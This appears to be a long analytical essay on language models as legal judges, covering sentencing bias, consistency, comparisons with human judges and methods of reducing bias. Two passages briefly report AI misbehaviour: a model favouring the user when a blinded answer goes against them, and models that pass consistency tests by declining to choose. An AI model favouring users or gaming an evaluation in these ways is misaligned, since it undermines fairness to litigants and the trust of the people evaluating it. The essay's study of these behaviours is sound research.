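All these error rates are calculated on the assumption that the reference is right, and for reoffending the reference is an arrest record. Nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that this undermines the usual defence of COMPAS, which is that Black defendants reoffend more often, so unequal error rates are unavoidable and correcting them would endanger the public.

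Suppose, for example, that 40% of people in both groups reoffend, but the police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, both measured against arrests, the identity gives false positive rates of 26% and 15%. The trade-off in this example comes entirely from policing, because both groups reoffend at the same rate.

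Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also apply fairness constraints to the COMPAS data and conclude that these need not worsen predictions of violent crime, which they consider the predictions that matter. They rightly point out that a loss of accuracy measured against a biased record may not be a real loss. But without a record of true offending, nobody can show how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the constraints might harm the public in ways the data can't reveal. They also find that models like COMPAS add to the racial bias in the data. However, they treat ProPublica's data as the data behind COMPAS, when it covers people whom COMPAS had already scored, so it is harder to tell how much bias the real score added.

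The problem is worse for sentencing. Arrest records are an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a crime, but that question at least has a correct answer. The "correct" sentence in JudiFair is only what one court decided, and another court might reasonably have decided differently.

A model that copies a prejudiced court will look accurate, but JudiFair's design makes it hard to predict how this copying affects the comparison between groups. Suppose courts give burglars 24 months if they belong to group A and 30 if they belong to group B, and a model copies this perfectly. For a real group A burglar, the model's error is 0 on the version of the case that labels the burglar as A and 6 months on the version that labels the burglar as B. These errors are swapped for a real group B burglar.

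A model that adds 6 months for group membership has an average error of 3 months on both versions if the sample contains equal numbers of real burglars from each group, so the test finds no imbalance. If 90% of the real burglars belong to group A, the average error is 0.6 months for the A versions and 5.4 months for the B versions, so the same model looks much less accurate for group B. The result depends on the makeup of the sample, and most defendants in Chinese judgments are Han men.

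A model's accuracy can come mainly from copying the habits of individual judges. *The Judge Variable* describes a study that predicted asylum decisions and found that information about the court mattered more to the predictions than the legal grounds of a claim. When the researchers kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the model's score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. The task had become easier because these judges' habits were more extreme, not because the model had learned more law. A prediction based on which judge hears the claim can be accurate because an asylum seeker's chances depend on the judge, which is a flaw in the system.

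### Are more accurate models more biased?

If court records contain bias, a model that imitates them more closely might become both more accurate and more biased. Hu and colleagues report that among their 15 models, those with a lower mean absolute error had more biased labels (p = 0.004). They suggest that models become more accurate but less fair when they learn from real judgments.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the paper's table, the correlation between mean absolute error and the number of biased labels is −0.70. Much of this correlation comes from LFM 40B, which has by far the largest error and the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation is −0.42 and no longer significant (p = 0.14). If Phi 4, which has the most biased labels and the second-smallest error, is also left out, the correlation weakens to −0.18.

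| Models included | Measure of error | Correlation with number of biased labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15, temperature 0 | Months | −0.70 | 0.004 |
| 14, without LFM 40B | Months | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| 14, without LFM 40B | Per cent | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| All 13, temperature 1 | Months | −0.16 | 0.60 |

With 14 models, a real but moderate correlation could fail to reach statistical significance, so these figures don't disprove the claim. But LFM 40B is weak evidence for it. Its answers are so erratic that noise probably increases its errors and hides its biases, which would produce this correlation even without a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

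A count of biased labels also leaves out the size of each bias. Phi 4 has 39 biased labels and Qwen2.5 7B has 25, but describing the defendant as a woman has a smaller effect on Phi 4's sentences. It shortens them by about 3%, while it lengthens Qwen2.5 7B's by about 11%. Phi 4 is also more accurate, with an average error of 48 months compared with 80 months for Qwen2.5 7B.

Theory doesn't support a general trade-off between accuracy and fairness either. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions that are calibrated overall, a model's accuracy fixes its total unfairness, meaning miscalibration and unequal errors between groups. Changes that leave accuracy the same can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, so reducing the total requires more accurate predictions. However, the theorem defines fairness relative to recorded outcomes,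 so it misses any prejudice that is also present in those outcomes. It also doesn't apply directly to models that recommend prison terms and are wrong by 219% on average.

A better experiment would start with one model and train a copy of it on court judgments. Researchers could then run both models many times on the same counterfactual prompts and compare the size of each bias. If the copy's sentences were closer to the courts' and it also added more months for group B than the original did, that would be evidence that it had learned the courts' bias along with their sentencing.

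## Comparison with human judges

The 15 models tested in JudiFair missed the courts' sentences by about 65 months on average, but a second judge would not have matched those sentences either, because judges disagree with one another, sometimes by years. Courts also give some groups longer sentences than others. A court considering a model needs to know whether it would do better or worse than human judges on both problems.

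### How much judges disagree

TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, compared judges within the same federal courthouse in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. Criminal cases in a courthouse generally go to judges at random, so over many cases each judge should see a similar mix of crimes, which makes their sentences comparable. In half of the 159 courthouses, judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more. The difference was over 60 months in five courthouses and zero in seven. These differences seem to be between the harshest and most lenient judges in each courthouse, so two judges picked at random would usually be closer.

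The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, studied 30 cities in a similar way. Differences between judges' sentences widened in 23 of them after a 2007 Supreme Court ruling gave judges more freedom to depart from the guidelines. Philadelphia was the extreme case. According to Stephen Lee, one judge there gave sentences more than 20% above the city's average, and another around 40% below it.

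Sentences also differ between groups. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than those of white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. When it excluded probation and compared only prison terms, the gaps shrank to 4.7% and 1.9%, and Hispanic women received terms 5.9% shorter than those of white women. Much of the disadvantage for Black and Hispanic men therefore came from being less likely to avoid prison, so a test that compared only prison terms would miss it.

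All these figures compare different defendants, whose cases may differ in ways the records leave out. Giving several judges the same file rules out such differences. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reprints results from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann in which 13 US federal judges read identical files about a car accident and decided which state's law applied. Six chose Kansas and seven chose Nebraska, so two of those judges picked at random would disagree 54% of the time.

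### Average bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), divide errors of judgment into two parts. Average bias is how far the typical decision is from the right one, and noise is how widely decisions scatter around their own average. The two add up when squared:

average squared error = (average bias)² + (noise)²

Suppose everybody agreed that a burglar should get 24 months, and four judges gave him 18, 24, 30 and 36. Their average is 27, so their average bias is 3 months. The noise is the standard deviation of the four sentences, about 6.7 months. The judges' average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, or 9 + 45 = 54. A model that gives him 30 months on every run has twice the judges' average bias, 6 months, but no noise, so its average squared error is lower, at 36.

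That victory depends on the squaring, which counts one error of 12 months as heavily as four errors of 6. Without it, the judges and the model are equally wrong, by 6 months on average. (Average bias here is a shift that affects everyone. A model that was 6 months too harsh on every defendant would have plenty of it without being biased for or against any group.)

Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right sentence, by comparing the answers with each other. Measuring average bias requires a correct answer, which sentencing rarely provides. Judging models on noise alone would still be a mistake, because a consistent model can be wrong. *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, a small hackathon project by Ng, Reese and Zeneli, found two models whose predictions of legal decisions hardly varied and were right about as often as chance.

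### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested whether 31 US federal judges would follow precedent or their sympathies. Each judge had an hour to decide an appeal closely based on a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. He argued that the prosecution had to prove he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required no such proof, which supported the conviction, while the others received one that required it, which supported reversal.

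There were also two versions of the defendant. One expressed deep regret and helped to lead a reconciliation commission after the war, while the other publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers treated this difference as legally irrelevant to his guilt.

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times, at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how often each group, including 91 law students who had done the same exercise, upheld the conviction. The percentages are approximate because they come from the published differences between groups.

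| Decisions upholding the conviction | Precedent supports it | Precedent is against it | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |

Precedent clearly affected GPT-4o, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. The judges, by contrast, were far harder on the unrepentant defendant, and their response to precedent went in the wrong direction, though not by a statistically significant amount.

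*Judge AI* is generous in concluding that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. When the precedent pointed to reversal, the model still upheld about three convictions in four. A court could lawfully depart from the precedent because it was not strictly binding, but that justifies the human judges' departures as much as the model's. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding decisions because real appeals courts usually do. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead, it followed precedent more closely. It also began to react to the defendant's character, but in the opposite direction from the judges, agreeing more often with the conviction of the repentant man.

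None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions, probably by accident, which GPT-4o never did. Getting the model to imitate the judges was also hard. When the prompt stated that real judges consider sympathy, the model mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. When prompted to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case.

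Posner and Saran then tried six newer models. All but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by about 59 percentage points on average. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time.

Some newer models did react to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures tested, and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it received summaries of the longest documents, whereas these models could read everything. The summaries can't explain the difference, though, because the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

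### Which state's law applies to a car accident

Because American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car accident case that had divided Klerman and Spamann's judges. In that case, a woman is badly injured while her friend is driving, and the court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which law applies.

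In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others it sits in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where the driver and the passenger both lived. They also varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was home, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

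GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges followed it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic party.

The judges' 52% looks like coin-tossing, but it depends heavily on which version they happened to receive.

| | Judges who followed the law | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's fixed rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
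| South Dakota's flexible standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |

Nearly four in five judges received the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. Under its standard, judges weigh several connections, including where the injury happened and where the parties live. One judge chose Kansas although both people lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. If the standard permits this reasonable argument, the judges' only clear errors are the three in Wyoming and any outright mistakes in South Dakota.

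Seventeen judges chose Nebraska law even when both people lived in Kansas. Nine of them wrote that the two lived in different states, because they had counted the driver's move after the accident, which should have made no difference.

Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each followed it in 50%, slightly less often than the judges.

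### Rules against justice in 50,000 decisions

Each of the two experiments concerns a single case. Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments and about 50,000 decisions in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges, on short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result.

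People tended to balance law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Making the models give reasons or supplying precedents had little effect, although both matter to people. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

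This complicates the idea that models are natural legalists. If a single instruction can switch a model from applying rules to seeking justice, whoever writes the instruction has settled the hardest part of the case before the model reads it. In *Judge AI*, however, telling GPT-4o to decide as a "legal realist", someone who gives weight to social consequences, did not change its verdict. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that instruction was to adopt a philosophy of judging, while Katz and Zamir's was to decide by justice itself.

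*AI and the Law*, a summary of related research, describes a similar contrast in contract disputes. When the other party faced real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. Some of that difference comes from how the comparison was set up, because 25 runs of one model are like one judge answering 25 times, not like 25 judges with different careers and temperaments. It would be fairer to compare differences between judges with differences between models, which can be very large. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment that asked models whether to break a contract. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%, even though every model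 had the same facts and correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would become profitable. If each court bought a different model, litigants could face as much variation as they do now.

### Why steady models waver on split appeals

GPT-5's perfect record seems to conflict with the results on the 500 split appeals, where GPT-4o sided with each party at least once in 43% of cases. One reason for the difference is how clearly the law settles the question. GPT-4o's answers in the accident case are good evidence of this, because the model and most of the facts stayed the same while the legal test changed. It made no errors under Wyoming's fixed rule, but under South Dakota's standard it chose Nebraska 21 times, apparently out of 50 runs, when both people lived in Kansas.

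GPT-4o was also inconsistent on the war crimes appeal, another close question. When Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, including the one meant to reproduce the model's random choices, 24 outcomes changed. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed much the same, so the averages were more reliable than any single decision.

Part of the contrast also comes from the use of newer models. GPT-5 was consistent even under South Dakota's vague standard, where GPT-4o was not. But recent models still give inconsistent answers on close cases, as Suttle and Lillis found when they ran split appeals through them repeatedly. Running GPT-5 on the 500 appeals would help show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the easier question.

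Human judges are inconsistent on these appeals too, in that they disagree with each other. Researchers chose the cases because one of the three judges had dissented, so two judges picked at random from the same panel disagree two-thirds of the time. Two runs of GPT-4o would differ at most 22% of the time on average. The comparison favors the model, because the cases were chosen for disagreement among judges and not for inconsistency in GPT-4o, but it does show that an unstable answer on a split appeal is a poor reason to prefer a human.

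### Error or equity

Judges who depart from the rules may be making mistakes, or they may be doing something valuable that the models don't. In the war crimes appeal, the case that they made a mistake is fairly strong. Joining a reconciliation commission after a war doesn't change whether a man aided crimes during it. It might be a reason for a shorter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether to uphold the conviction. Someone could argue that remorse is evidence about his earlier state of mind, but none of the judges did.

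*Judge AI* also discusses a 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model that considered only this risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. This was partly because many judges kept people in jail based on the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the law had deliberately excluded.

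The accident case supports the more generous reading. Judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suspect that some judges could not accept giving a disfigured woman a third of what the court thought her injuries were worth. The pattern isn't statistically significant, but the sentiment is fairly common in real courts. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment, so a judge who avoided the cap arguably anticipated a change in the law.

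In his 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner emphasized the resemblance between models and law students by asking whether anyone would want students to be judges. The resemblance isn't decisive evidence that GPT-4o is the worse judge, although *Judge AI* treats it that way. Students may follow precedent more carefully than busy professionals and still lack the other skills the job requires, such as managing a trial or knowing when a witness is lying, so resembling them on one written exercise doesn't make a model worse at that exercise.

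A better argument for human discretion is that rules can't foresee every case, and somebody has to notice when one produces an absurd result. But judges often do this without saying so, and a litigant can appeal against a stated reason but not against sympathy the judgment doesn't mention. In close cases, Posner prefers that a human flip the coin "so we can argue about it", but we can do that only if the judge admits the case could have gone either way.

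Following rules may also become more attractive because machines are good at it. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* contrasts "codified justice" with "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment. It predicts that AI in the courts will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice. If that happens, people may come to define good judging by results like GPT-5's 200 out of 200.

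Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to the further claim that when judges ask models what legal words mean, consistent answers are objective ones. For example, whether a sign banning vehicles from a park covers a baby stroller depends on which context counts, such as a dictionary definition, ordinary speech or the harm the sign was meant to prevent, and choosing among these is a value judgment. Pruss and Allen accept that if every judge used the same model with the same prompt, the answers might become more consistent and less dependent on each judge's quirks. But the subjective choices would only move, as in Coan and Surden's "law of conservation of judgment", to the people who selected the training data, designed the model and wrote the prompt, where litigants can't see them.

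In the accident case, GPT-5 scored 100% under South Dakota's standard because Klerman and Spamann treated a shared home as decisive. If they had given more weight to the place of the accident, the same 100 answers would have been just as consistent but would have scored zero.

### One mistake in every court

GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the accident case because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the model favours the law of the parties' shared home, whatever the local rule requires. Ten of the 13 human judges got Wyoming's rule right. If every court in Wyoming relied on GPT-4.1, they could decide every such case wrongly.

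Disagreement among judges is unfair to people whose cases go to the wrong judge, but it also exposes mistakes. A lawyer who loses can point to another court that decided the same question differently, and a higher court can then settle it. When every court gets its answer from the same model, lawyers have no conflicting decision to cite, and the model's consistency may even be mistaken for proof that the law is clear.

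Adding more copies of the model doesn't reduce its errors. Suppose three judges each get 20% of cases wrong, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong in only 10.4% of cases, because at least two judges have to get the same case wrong. Three copies of a model that always fails on the same 20% of cases will still be wrong in 20%. Real judges fall somewhere in between, since their mistakes aren't fully independent; nine of them, for example, misread the driver's move in the same way.

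Bias against a group is also harder to escape when all the courts follow the same model. A defendant who faces a prejudiced judge might have been assigned a fairer one, and may find one on appeal. If a model adds 10% to the sentences of one ethnic group and all the courts follow it, a defendant from that group gets the longer sentence whichever judge hears the case, including on appeal.

An advantage of uniform errors is that testing can easily reveal them. A few runs of the Wyoming case would have exposed GPT-4.1's mistake, whereas a human judge can't decide the same case 25 times with no memory of the last attempt. But the testing has to be repeated whenever the model changes. GPT-4o, the older of the two OpenAI models, applied Wyoming's rule correctly in every run, so a court that upgraded to GPT-4.1 would have started getting this question wrong every time.

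## Methods for reducing inconsistency and bias

A court that finds an error like GPT-4.1's can switch to another model or try to correct the one it has. Researchers have proposed many corrections but developed most of them for models that grade chatbot answers or summaries, and few have been tested on court cases. The last column of the table shows how much of the evidence comes from law.

| Correction | What it can reduce | Extra cost | Evidence from legal cases |
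|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Repeat instability | One run per vote | For the problem, not the remedy |
| Both orders of argument | Effects of order | Twice the runs | For the problem, not the remedy |
| Redaction | Inconsistency and bias tied to the removed facts | Redacting and checking | Yes, on police reports |
| Blinded copy of the model | The same | At least one more run | No |
| Instruction to ignore a fact | Bias, in part | Almost none | No |
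| Longer reasoning | Some errors | Longer answers, sometimes several runs | Some, on guilt |
| Statutes and precedents | Mistakes about the law | A legal search | Yes, for accuracy but not for bias |
| Further training | Bias and unequal errors | Training, then new tests | Some |

### Voting over repeated runs

Suppose a model favours the employer in 70% of its runs on an appeal. Two single runs then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the court runs the file nine times and takes the majority, the chance that the employer wins the vote is

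sum over *k* from 5 to 9 of C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*) = 0.90

Two separate nine-run votes therefore disagree only 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of the time. Voting makes the result depend much less on luck, but it requires nine times as many model runs.

Taking the majority recommendation from repeated runs can make bias worse. Suppose the model recommends prison in 55% of runs for burglars from group B and 45% for burglars from group A, on otherwise identical files. With a majority vote over nine runs, it recommends prison 62% of the time for group B and 38% for group A, so the gap grows from 10 points to 24.

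| Runs per vote | Two votes disagree (70% case) | Gap between groups (55% and 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 10 points |
| 3 | 34% | 15 points |
| 9 | 18% | 24 points |
| 25 | 3% | 39 points |

A majority vote over repeated runs makes the model's more frequent answer even more frequent, so the gap between two groups grows when their rates are on opposite sides of 50% and shrinks when both are well to one side. If the model recommends prison in 90% of runs for group B and 80% for group A, a majority vote over nine runs reduces the gap from 10 points to about 2. Voting therefore concentrates the bias in close cases, where a judge is most likely to want help.

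Sentence lengths are easier to handle because the court can average them. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 6 months, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 2 months, and a 3-month gap between groups stays the same. For a yes-or-no question, the court could show the judge the count, such as "5 of 9 for prison", which also leaves the gap between groups unchanged.

Majority voting across repeated runs can make answers more accurate when the most common answer is right. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs matched human ratings better than a single run did on average. But *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that when a wrong answer is the most common one, more votes only increase confidence in it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that when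 a model's majority vote was wrong on difficult exam questions, the wrong runs often agreed on a single answer, even though their reasoning varied.

On the 500 split appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that three models mostly contradicted themselves on different cases, so having different models vote would remove much of the inconsistency. But the models agreed with one another far more often than with the court, and a vote would preserve any bias they share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that models trained on overlapping data acquire common biases, so their errors can never be fully independent.

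### Running both orders of argument

Suttle and Lillis found that the order of the parties can change a model's verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. An obvious precaution is to submit each case in both orders. If the same party wins both times, the court keeps the verdict. If not, the case goes to the judge without a recommendation. Repeated votes don't replace this step, because nine runs in the same order would reinforce the bias that order creates.

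(A cheaper option is to choose the order at random. Neither claimants nor defendants then benefit overall, but an individual litigant can still lose because of a coin toss.)

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the two-order method on five models that compared pairs of chatbot answers. When a model's choice changed with the order, the method recorded a tie. On 400 ordinary pairs, agreement with human preferences rose by 1 to 5 points. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, accuracy fell for every model, by up to 11 points. Soumik concludes that the method is harmful on such material and recommends against it for high-stakes evaluation.

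That advice doesn't carry over to courts very well. The losses arose because a tie counted as a wrong answer, whereas a court that hands a case back to a judge loses a correct recommendation and some time but hasn't decided the case wrongly. There is also decent evidence that it hands back the right cases. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four grading models matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where the order made no difference, but only on 47% to 51% of pairs where it did. A verdict that depends on the order is thus about as good as a guess, though one that stays the same when the order is swapped can still be wrong a third of the time.

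The number of unresolved cases depends partly on the prompt. With a bare prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of Soumik's ordinary pairs. The figure fell to 12.5% when the prompt required scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning. Courts should also watch for models that pass a consistency test by refusing to choose. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts pairs on which a model picks the same winner twice separately from pairs on which it answers "equal" twice, because both results are consistent but only the first produces a decision.

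### Removing names and characteristics

Deleting "group A" from the burglary file is easy. The difficulty is finding everything else in the file that gives the same information.

The best legal evidence comes from California, where a 2022 law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report with names, race and skin colour redacted. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they built to redact these reports with GPT-4.1. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. After bc2 redacted 1,067 reports from across the United States, 3.3% still contained something that the law requires offices to remove. The figure rose to 6.7% when the count included locations, which bc2 is also designed to remove.

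The first version of bc2 failed on 30.0% of reports, partly because it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues found these gaps by testing, then measured the improved version on the same reports. They acknowledge that its true failure rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured one.

Even perfect redaction would leave clues to an arrestee's race. Walia and colleagues measured these clues by training a statistical model to tell reports about white arrestees from reports about others. Given one of each from the same county, the model ranked them correctly 82% of the time using everything in the report, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 70% without the details that the law covers, and to 63% without locations, hair colour and eye colour as well. Using only basic facts that prosecutors cannot avoid knowing, such as the alleged offence,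 the model was right 53% of the time. The 70% and 63% figures assume that the redaction missed nothing.

Some of the remaining clues have to stay. A victim's words in African American English may suggest someone's race, but rewriting them would alter the evidence. In a racially motivated assault, race is part of the case. Long texts also contain many weak clues that reveal more in combination. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed every explicit personal disclosure from people's chatbot conversations, and a Llama model could still infer their gender with a score of 0.76 and their country with 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.52 and 0.26. A witness statement is shorter than a chat history, so it should reveal less.

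None of this shows that redaction makes decisions fairer. Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial of redaction's effect on charging, but this paper reports no results from it. They also warn that people who can't see a suspect's race may assume everyone belongs to the group they see most often and treat all suspects more harshly. A model might do the same. Redaction also doesn't reliably fix unequal errors, as the predictions for the Broward defendants showed.

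### Asking a blinded copy

Neither a judge nor a model can forget having read that the burglar belongs to group B, but software can start a fresh copy of the model that never saw it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used this to test whether instructions to ignore a characteristic work. The test covered 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, but no court cases. Christian and Mazor wrote each decision in versions for two genders and four races, plus one version that mentioned neither.

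They then measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the blind version, using the logarithm of the odds of "yes". On this scale, an increase of 1.34 raises a 50% probability to 79%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
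| Consider only a redacted version placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although most instructions narrowed the gaps between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three, while the redacted version in the last row left no significant gap. The instructions also shifted answers for everyone, usually towards "yes", which a court would miss if it only compared groups. For example, if telling a model to ignore ethnicity added 6 months to every burglar's sentence, all the sentences would be wrong even though the groups were treated equally.

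Giving the models the answer of a properly blinded copy worked much better. They mostly adopted it, their answers came closer to the blind ones than with no correction, and no significant bias by race or gender remained. The models did poorly when they had to arrange this themselves. GPT-4.1 never consulted a copy when told only not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, it consulted one only 24% of the time, and a third of those requests revealed the person's gender by using "he" or "she".

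A court would do better to have ordinary software send the redacted file automatically. The best reason to send a model the full file as well is that somebody has to notice when a redacted fact matters in law, and a model that sees both the full file and the blind answer can flag the conflict. If the model overrides the blind answer, the override is at least visible. In a second experiment, on 60 invented disputes that included custody and inheritance, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing favouritism, which is a strong reading of a 7-point difference, but nobody would have seen the difference without the blinded copy.

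### Longer reasoning and a defence lawyer

Reasoning before answering helps some models with some tasks. In Soumik's tests, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 74% to 87% but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that models showed fewer extreme order effects without step-by-step reasoning. The evidence from legal tasks is just as mixed. Of two reasoning models, o1 was fairly consistent on split appeals, while DeepSeek R1 was erratic on JudiFair. A model may also settle on an answer early and use the rest of its reasoning to justify it.

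The facts in a criminal judgment usually follow the prosecution's account, so a model that reasons carefully from them will convict. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, call this lean towards conviction guilty bias. It affects all defendants rather than a particular group. They had Qwen2.5 7B extract the elements of the crime and then decide in three steps whether the defendant committed the act, had a justification and was responsible. On Chinese cases, this cut the share of guilty defendants wrongly acquitted from 70% to 4%, but raised the share of innocent defendants wrongly convicted from 30% to 53%.

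Jeong and Lee's remedy is a second copy of the model that acts as a defence lawyer. At each step, it looks for reasonable doubt in the provisional answer, and the first copy then decides again. The table shows the effect on 3,412 real South Korean judgments. For the two commercial models, Jeong and Lee report figures only for wrongful convictions.

| Model | Innocent defendants convicted, without / with lawyer | Guilty defendants acquitted, without / with lawyer |
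|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% / 17% | 10% / 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% / 30% | 1% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% / 46% | 45% / 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% / 58% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% / 62% | – |

For Qwen, this is an improvement, because the drop in wrongful convictions is three times the rise in wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee argue that wrongful convictions are worse because they are irreversible, and most criminal lawyers would accept the trade. For Llama, the lawyer increased wrongful convictions, and for GPT-4.1 mini it made little difference. Jeong and Lee didn't test whether the lawyer's arguments are equally good for every kind of defendant. If they raise more doubt in one group's cases, the lawyer could reduce guilty bias but create unequal errors between groups. Each case also takes up to nine requests to the model instead of one.

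A neutral critic that only checked the reasoning did not help. When Jeong and Lee used one in place of the lawyer on another set of Chinese cases, the model convicted 56% of innocent defendants, compared with 23% with the lawyer.

### Supplying statutes and precedents

A model can also receive the relevant law along with the case file, usually from a search program that finds statutes and earlier cases and adds them to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval, mainly reduces mistakes about what the law is. It works well when the texts are correct and badly when they have been altered, as the questions about European Union legislation showed.

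Whether retrieval reduces bias is much less clear. Hu and colleagues suggest trying it but did not test it. Statutes might help by narrowing the range of defensible sentences, but precedents could increase bias. A search program that ranks earlier cases by similarity might count membership in group B as a similarity and return mostly cases of group B burglars. If courts gave those burglars longer sentences, the precedents would seem to justify another longer sentence. Redacting group membership from the file before the search would prevent the most direct form of this problem.

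### Training on corrected data

Further training changes the model itself, so it adds nothing to the cost of each case. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes the usual method of training a model on examples that differ only in an irrelevant cue until it learns to disregard that cue. For sentencing, the examples would be pairs like the two burglary files, both with the same correct sentence.

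Further training on specialised legal datasets improved a combined score for fairness and accuracy in tests on Indian criminal law that varied people's identities. This is encouraging, but the combined score can rise because of accuracy alone, so it is weaker evidence about bias than a separate fairness score would be.

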